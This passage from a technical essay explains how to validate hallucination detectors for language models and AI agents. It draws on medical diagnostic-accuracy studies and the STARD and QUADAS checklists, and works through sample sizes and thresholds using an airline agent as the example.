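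The results differ partly because the two tests measured different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after a doctor had acted. A selection diagram would show this difference as a square pointing to the label, in addition to any pointing to the patients. The 0.63 is therefore good evidence that the model was not useful at Michigan, but it does not show how much accuracy the model lost by moving between hospitals.

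Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, later tested one set of scores from the model's second version against three standard definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. It also depended on the mix of patients. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases. Most of the other encounters were with people whom the emergency department sent home. Very few of them had sepsis, which made them easy to classify.

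Results also differ between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the original version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at four health systems, each of which had first adjusted it using its own records. Its AUROCs were 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Even after this adjustment, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold.

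### X-ray classifiers that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. A model trained on images from both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospital network.

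Much of the 0.931 came from recognizing the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of these images. It used clues such as the metal markers technicians place beside patients, but most parts of an image were enough to identify the hospital. Pooling tasks with different error rates created the same shortcut in RAGTruth.

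To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that all had a pneumonia prevalence of 5% and differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue, the networks did better where the clue was present and apparently worse where it was not. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise.)

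The original fall from 0.931 to 0.815 seems to reflect an exaggerated pooled figure rather than a loss from moving to Indiana. Within single hospitals, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, no better than at Indiana, so its ability to detect pneumonia seems to have transferred well. Networks trained at only one hospital did show a transfer loss. At Mount Sinai, a network trained at NIH scored 0.695, compared with 0.802 for one trained at Mount Sinai.

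*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* reports a similar drop. Networks that did well on images from a hospital in Guangzhou had average F1 scores up to 0.19 lower on a dataset from Hainan. The Hainan doctors also tested for the microbe responsible, so both the images and the reference standard had changed.

### When the language model is updated

When a company updates a language model, it changes the outputs that a hallucination detector judges, whereas a new version of a sepsis model leaves the patients the same. If the detector is a probe, updating the language model also changes the detector's readings.

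A change in the errors alone can make a large difference to a detector's accuracy. Suppose the old model gives 1,000 answers with 160 blatant errors and 40 subtle ones, and the new model makes 16 blatant errors and 20 subtle ones. Assume for now that the detector scores each kind of answer as before.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 36 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 57% |
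| Correct answers flagged | 80 | 96 |
| PPV | 66% | 18% |
| Errors missed | 45 | 15 |

Users see a third as many undetected errors because the model has improved, even though the detector looks much worse. A developer who watched only the detector's accuracy might wrongly conclude that the update had made the product less safe. But reviewers now read almost five false alarms for each real error, so the warnings may no longer be worth reviewing.

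However, a probe's scores may change when the model is trained further, because the probe's weights apply to particular numbers in the hidden states and training can change what those numbers represent. The model's errors and the probe's scores then change together, and reweighting can't separate the two changes. Until the developer has labelled some of the new model's answers, the old results give at best a guess at the probe's accuracy on that model.

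A judge model that reads only text avoids part of this problem, because it gives the same sentence the same score whichever model wrote it. A developer can get a similar benefit from a probe by keeping the old model and having it read the new model's answers. Obeso and colleagues found that probes lost little accuracy when reading text from other models, although they did not test successive versions of one model. With either method, the new model can still make a different mix of errors, so the developer needs to label a sample of its answers to measure that mix.

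### What unlabelled data can reveal

Labels are expensive, so developers would like to detect a loss of accuracy from the scores alone. The simplest thing to monitor is the share of outputs that the detector flags. With 20% of answers wrong and a false positive rate of 10%, the detector flags 23% of answers when most errors are blatant and 17% when most are subtle. But the share flagged would also fall to 17% if the detector worked as well as before and the error rate had halved. Developers therefore can't tell from this drop alone whether the detector is missing more errors or there are fewer errors to catch.

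A detector's full set of scores contains more information than the share of outputs it flags. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) both estimate how well a classifier separates two groups in an unlabeled population by assuming something about how that population differs from the original one. The first paper warns that ordinary reweighting can perform poorly when the weights come from a bad model.

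Some drops in a detector's accuracy cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Suppose a legal chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and its detector flags 154 of the wrong ones. Then a legislature amends a law, and 50 correct answers that the detector had not flagged become wrong. The chatbot still gives the same answers, with the same hidden states and detector scores, so no calculation on them could show that sensitivity has fallen from 77% to 62%.

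A test for differences between settings can also raise a false alarm. A developer could train a classifier to tell benchmark outputs from deployed ones, which is one way to estimate the weights for reweighting. If the classifier succeeds, the settings differ, but the detector's accuracy may not have fallen. For example, a network could recognize X-rays from Indiana 96% of the time, yet the pneumonia detector did about as well there as within either of the hospitals it was trained on.

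That result also shows why adding more features to a reweighting method can make it fail. If the features identify the setting perfectly, the benchmark outputs and deployed outputs do not overlap. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) suggest concentrating on what they call prediction error modifiers, which are features associated with larger or smaller model errors. For a detector, these might include a question's difficulty but not its font. But leaving out an important one can make the reweighted estimate wrong.

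A developer with labels from several older settings can partly check the assumptions behind a prediction by using each setting separately to predict accuracy in the new one. If the predictions disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, though Steingrimsson and colleagues note that the data can't show which. If the predictions agree, they could still all be wrong, as they would be if a law had been amended since the labels were collected. Unlabelled data can therefore help a developer decide when and where to collect labels, but can't confirm that a detector still works.

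## What should a validation study do and report?

To find out whether a detector works in a new setting, a developer has to label outputs from that setting. A careless study can mislead as badly as an unsuitable benchmark. Medical researchers have developed two kinds of checklist for such studies, one listing what authors should report and the other helping readers judge the study's quality.

### STARD and STARD-AI

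The Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) first appeared in 2003. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains the 30 items of the current version. Under these guidelines, authors state what the test is for, how they found and chose participants, how they carried out the test and the reference standard, and how they handled missing or unclear results. They also give a table of counts that compares test results with true diagnoses, because researchers quite often miscalculate sensitivity and specificity.

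Under item 21, which covers spectrum, authors describe how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other conditions the rest had. Cohen and colleagues cite exercise tests for coronary disease, which detected 39% of patients with one diseased artery, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three. An overall sensitivity means little unless readers know how many patients were in each group.

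*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to AI systems. It has 40 items, of which 14 are new and 4 revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a plan for testing software that detects AI-written text. The new items include who labelled the data, how developers trained and tested the system, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and whether other people can inspect its stored outputs. Another is whether the mix of cases in the data matches the population in which people will use the system.

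*AUDIT-AI* treats published papers as the participants, which shows that the checklist can be adapted to text. It marks the items on disease severity as not applicable, but a study of hallucination detectors should keep them because the mix of blatant and subtle errors strongly affects sensitivity.

### Reporting is not quality

A poor study can satisfy a reporting checklist. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 100 convenient trivia questions, drops the ambiguous answers, shows the reviewers the detector's scores, and picks the threshold that gives the best result. A paper that describes all of this meets the STARD items on sampling, unclear results, blinding and thresholds. Cohen and colleagues explain that the blinding item is meant to inform readers, not to judge whether blinding is desirable.

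Reviewers use a different tool, QUADAS, to judge quality. In a background report for its second version, Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, in *Updating QUADAS*, proposed rating two things, the risk that a study's estimates are biased and how well the study applies to the reviewer's question. They deliberately left out items on reporting. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2011), in *QUADAS-2*, divided the assessment into four domains:

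| Domain | A question for a detector study |
|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the researchers take a random or consecutive sample and avoid dropping hard cases? |
| Index test | Did they fix the threshold in advance? |
| Reference standard | Did the labellers work without seeing the detector's scores? |
| Flow and timing | Did every output get the same check, and did the analysis include them all? |

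A newer version, *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, February 2026), replaced the domain on flow and timing with one on analysis. The other three domains now cover participants, the index test and the target condition. Reviewers begin by describing an ideal study for their question, then compare real studies with it. They also rate each estimate of accuracy separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. Separate ratings suit detector papers, where a single table may contain results from a carefully labelled dataset and a badly filtered one.

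Some evidence suggests that STARD has improved medical papers, but the gains seem limited. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2015 survey whose title reports "some improvements after 10 years of STARD". Other things changed in those years too, so a comparison over time can't show how much of the improvement STARD caused. Many papers still left out important information. Of 126 studies published in 2010, 88% stated no clear hypothesis, and only 15% of 351 studies published in 2012 had been registered.

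Recent studies still have reporting gaps. Of the 15 studies that *Clinical Applications of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Radiology* assessed against STARD, only 8 described how they recruited participants and only 5 explained their sample size. A longer checklist may not help much. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists length as a weakness of STARD-AI, along with its lack of detailed instructions and its reliance on voluntary use by journals and researchers.

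### A short checklist for detectors

The items below matter most for judging whether a detector's accuracy will hold elsewhere.

| Item | What to report | STARD 2015 item |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who acts on a flag and what they do | 3 |
| Sampling | Where the outputs came from, how the researchers chose them, and any filters | 6–9 |
| Severity mix | The number of errors of each kind, and the kinds of correct output | 21 |
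| Detector version | The exact language model, detector and settings | 10a |
| Threshold | Its value, and whether researchers fixed it before seeing test results | 12a |
| Reference standard | The definition of an error, and who or what applied it | 10b, 11 |
| Blinding | Whether labellers could see the detector's scores | 13b |
| Missing or unclear results | The number of refusals, failed runs and disputed labels, and their treatment | 15, 16 |
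| Subgroup accuracy | Results for each kind of error or task, marked as planned or exploratory | 17 |
| Intervals | The counts behind each figure, with 95% intervals | 23, 24 |

The next table applies this checklist to two papers. Obeso and colleagues tested probes on trivia and long answers, and Healy and colleagues tested probes on agents' tool calls. Neither group set out to follow STARD, and some of the ratings are debatable.

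| Item | Obeso and colleagues | Healy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Reported: monitoring during generation, with declining to answer as one response | Partly: four possible responses to a flag, with no choice among them |
| Sampling | Reported, including the trivia filter | Partly: names the source but not how they chose the calls |
| Severity mix | Partly: types and lengths of entities, but not how subtle the errors were | Absent: defines five kinds of error but counts none |
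| Detector version | Reported, with code | Partly: training settings, but not the exact Qwen model |
| Threshold | Partly: sensitivity at a 10% false positive rate, without the threshold | Partly: tuned on separate data, but no value given |
| Reference standard | Partly: full instructions and an audit for long answers, but an unnamed judge for trivia | Partly: matches the recorded call, without the full matching rules |
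| Blinding | Reported: the labelling instructions contain no probe scores | Reported: an automatic rule that doesn't use the probe |
| Missing or unclear results | Partly: explains the treatment but gives no counts | Absent: 2,000 calls for Qwen instead of 2,411, with no reason |
| Subgroup accuracy | Reported for types of entity | Absent for kinds of error |
| Intervals | Absent from the main results | Absent |

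Obeso and colleagues report more, but reporting alone isn't enough. Although they clearly describe the filter used in their trivia test, it removes most borderline questions, so a reviewer using QUADAS-2 would probably still rate the trivia result at high risk of bias.

The most serious gap in the tool-call paper is that it does not report accuracy separately for each type of error. Its abstract describes the method as particularly good at detecting wrong arguments and inappropriate tools, but the paper gives no separate results for either.

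### A study for one agent

Suppose an airline's AI agent changes bookings and sends customers 100,000 messages a month. The airline wants a detector to hold back risky messages until an employee has checked them. For the first month, the airline records the detector's scores without acting on them, so that the detector doesn't change what happens next.

The developer has to decide what counts as an error before collecting any labels. Here, a message is an error if it makes a claim about a booking, a price or the agent's own actions that the record of tool calls contradicts or doesn't support. A message that truthfully reports a bad decision is not an error, so the airline would need a separate check for those decisions. The unit is one message. A task is one customer's request, including any later conversations about it.

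The simplest sample is a random selection of the month's tasks, with every message in each. Consecutive tasks would also work if they covered enough days to include weekends and disruptions. The sample has to include tasks that crashed or that customers abandoned. It also has to include messages the detector didn't flag, because they contain all the errors it missed.

Two reviewers label each message independently. They see the full trajectory but not the detector's score, and a third reviewer settles disagreements. Some errors appear only later, for example when a passenger reaches the airport and has no seat, so the reviewers should recheck the bookings after the travel date, for both flagged and unflagged messages. The developer reports how often the first two reviewers agreed and how many messages remained unclear, and calculates accuracy twice, counting the unclear messages first as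 wrong and then as correct.

### How many messages?

To estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of wrong messages needed is about

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

If the developer expects a sensitivity of 70% and wants to know it to within 5 points, the study needs 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05², or about 323, wrong messages. If 5% of messages are wrong, finding that many takes about 6,460 random messages. Cohen and colleagues cite a survey of diagnostic studies published in eight leading journals in 2002, in which the median study had 118 participants. A random sample of 118 messages would contain about six wrong ones.

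This calculation treats messages as independent, but an agent that misreads a fare may repeat the wrong figure in three messages, and the detector may miss all three. If errors come in groups of m and the detector's results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so the developer needs about 12,900 messages. The interval also has to allow for the grouping. One way is to draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, then recalculate sensitivity using all of their messages. After this is repeated thousands of times, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

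PPV takes much less work to estimate because only flagged messages need checking. If about 27% of flags are correct, roughly 300 flagged messages give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, again before allowing for grouping.

### Reviewing more of the high scores

With random sampling, reviewers spend most of their time on correct messages with low scores. The developer can instead divide messages into bands by score and review a larger share of some bands. The developer then weights each reviewed message by the number of messages in its band divided by the number reviewed there. This is the same idea as the correction for partial checking, except that the developer plans the unequal checking in advance.

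In the example below, the detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, and most of the errors it misses score just below the threshold.

| Score band | Messages | Wrong messages | Reviewed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13,000 | 3,500 | 850 | 15.3 |
| Just below the threshold | 17,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 11.3 |
| Low | 70,000 | 300 | 1,570 | 44.6 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,920 | |

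Reviewing 3,920 messages gives the same margin of 5 points as 6,460 random ones, a saving of 39%. The most efficient number to review in each band is proportional to

c × N × √(r × (1 − r))

where N is the number of messages in the band and r is the share of them that are wrong. For flagged messages, c is 1 − Se, and for the other bands it is Se. The developer can get rough values of r and Se from a small pilot study.

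The saving comes from knowing where the missed errors are. If the developer divides messages only into flagged and unflagged, even the best split needs about 5,730 reviews. The plan in the table can also do slightly worse than a random sample of the same size. If the 1,500 missed errors were spread evenly over all unflagged messages, the plan's margin would be 6.9 points, compared with 6.4 for the random sample. This could easily happen with an agent that confidently reports sending an email it never sent, because the detector might give that message a very low score.

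The developer has to shuffle the bands together so that reviewers can't tell which band a message came from. Otherwise, reviewers who received a batch of high-scoring messages would know what the detector had found.

### Choosing the threshold

No threshold is best for every use. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* points out that whether a test is worth doing depends partly on the consequences of false negatives and false positives. Suppose each false alarm costs the airline $4 of an employee's time. The table shows the total cost of missed errors and false alarms per 1,000 messages, 50 of which are wrong, for three possible costs of a missed error. (The cost of a miss here means the extra cost compared with catching the error.)

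| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Errors missed | False alarms | Total if a miss costs $10 | Total if a miss costs $40 | Total if a miss costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | $376 | $1,276 | $6,076 |
| Middle | 70% | 10% | 15 | 95 | $530 | $980 | $3,380 |
| Low | 84% | 20% | 8 | 190 | $840 | $1,080 | $2,360 |

Each of the three thresholds is the cheapest in one column. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 7 more errors but adds 95 false alarms, which cost $380. The move therefore saves money if a miss costs more than $380/7, or about $54. By the same reasoning, the middle threshold is cheaper than the high one if a miss costs more than about $20.

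If the detector's score is an accurate probability of error, there is a simpler rule. The developer should flag a message when its risk is greater than

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which is 4/44, or 9%, if a miss costs $40. Detectors' scores are often poorly calibrated, so it is safer to compare total costs on labelled messages.

The best threshold also depends on prevalence. If only 1% of messages were wrong and a miss still cost $40, the middle threshold would cost $516 per 1,000 messages, more than the $400 cost of having no detector. The high threshold would cost about $319. If some errors do much more harm than others, the developer should add up the costs for each kind separately, since a detector could catch many wrong seat numbers but miss false promises of refunds.

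The developer should choose the threshold using earlier labelled messages, then fix it before the study begins. Cohen and colleagues warn that choosing the best-performing threshold after seeing the results tends to exaggerate accuracy, especially in small studies.

### When to repeat the study

The original plan should list the changes that would require a new study. For the airline, these include a new language model (since an update can change both the errors and a probe's scores), new tools or instructions for the agent, a new version of the detector, and a new definition of an error. A new group of customers or a new kind of request should also require a new study. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) concludes that linear probes can be useful for monitoring medical question answering within one dataset, but are not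 yet a safety check that transfers between datasets.

Some changes are unplanned, so the airline should keep reviewing a small random sample of unflagged messages. In the example, 1.7% of these messages are wrong, so reviewers who check 300 a month should find about five errors. If the error rate had not changed and errors were independent, they would find 11 or more in about 2% of months. The airline could therefore run a new study whenever reviewers find that many. This check would catch a tripling of the error rate about 90% of the time in any one month, but a doubling less than half the time. The rate could rise because the agent is making more mistakes or because the detector is missing a larger share of them, and the new study would show which.
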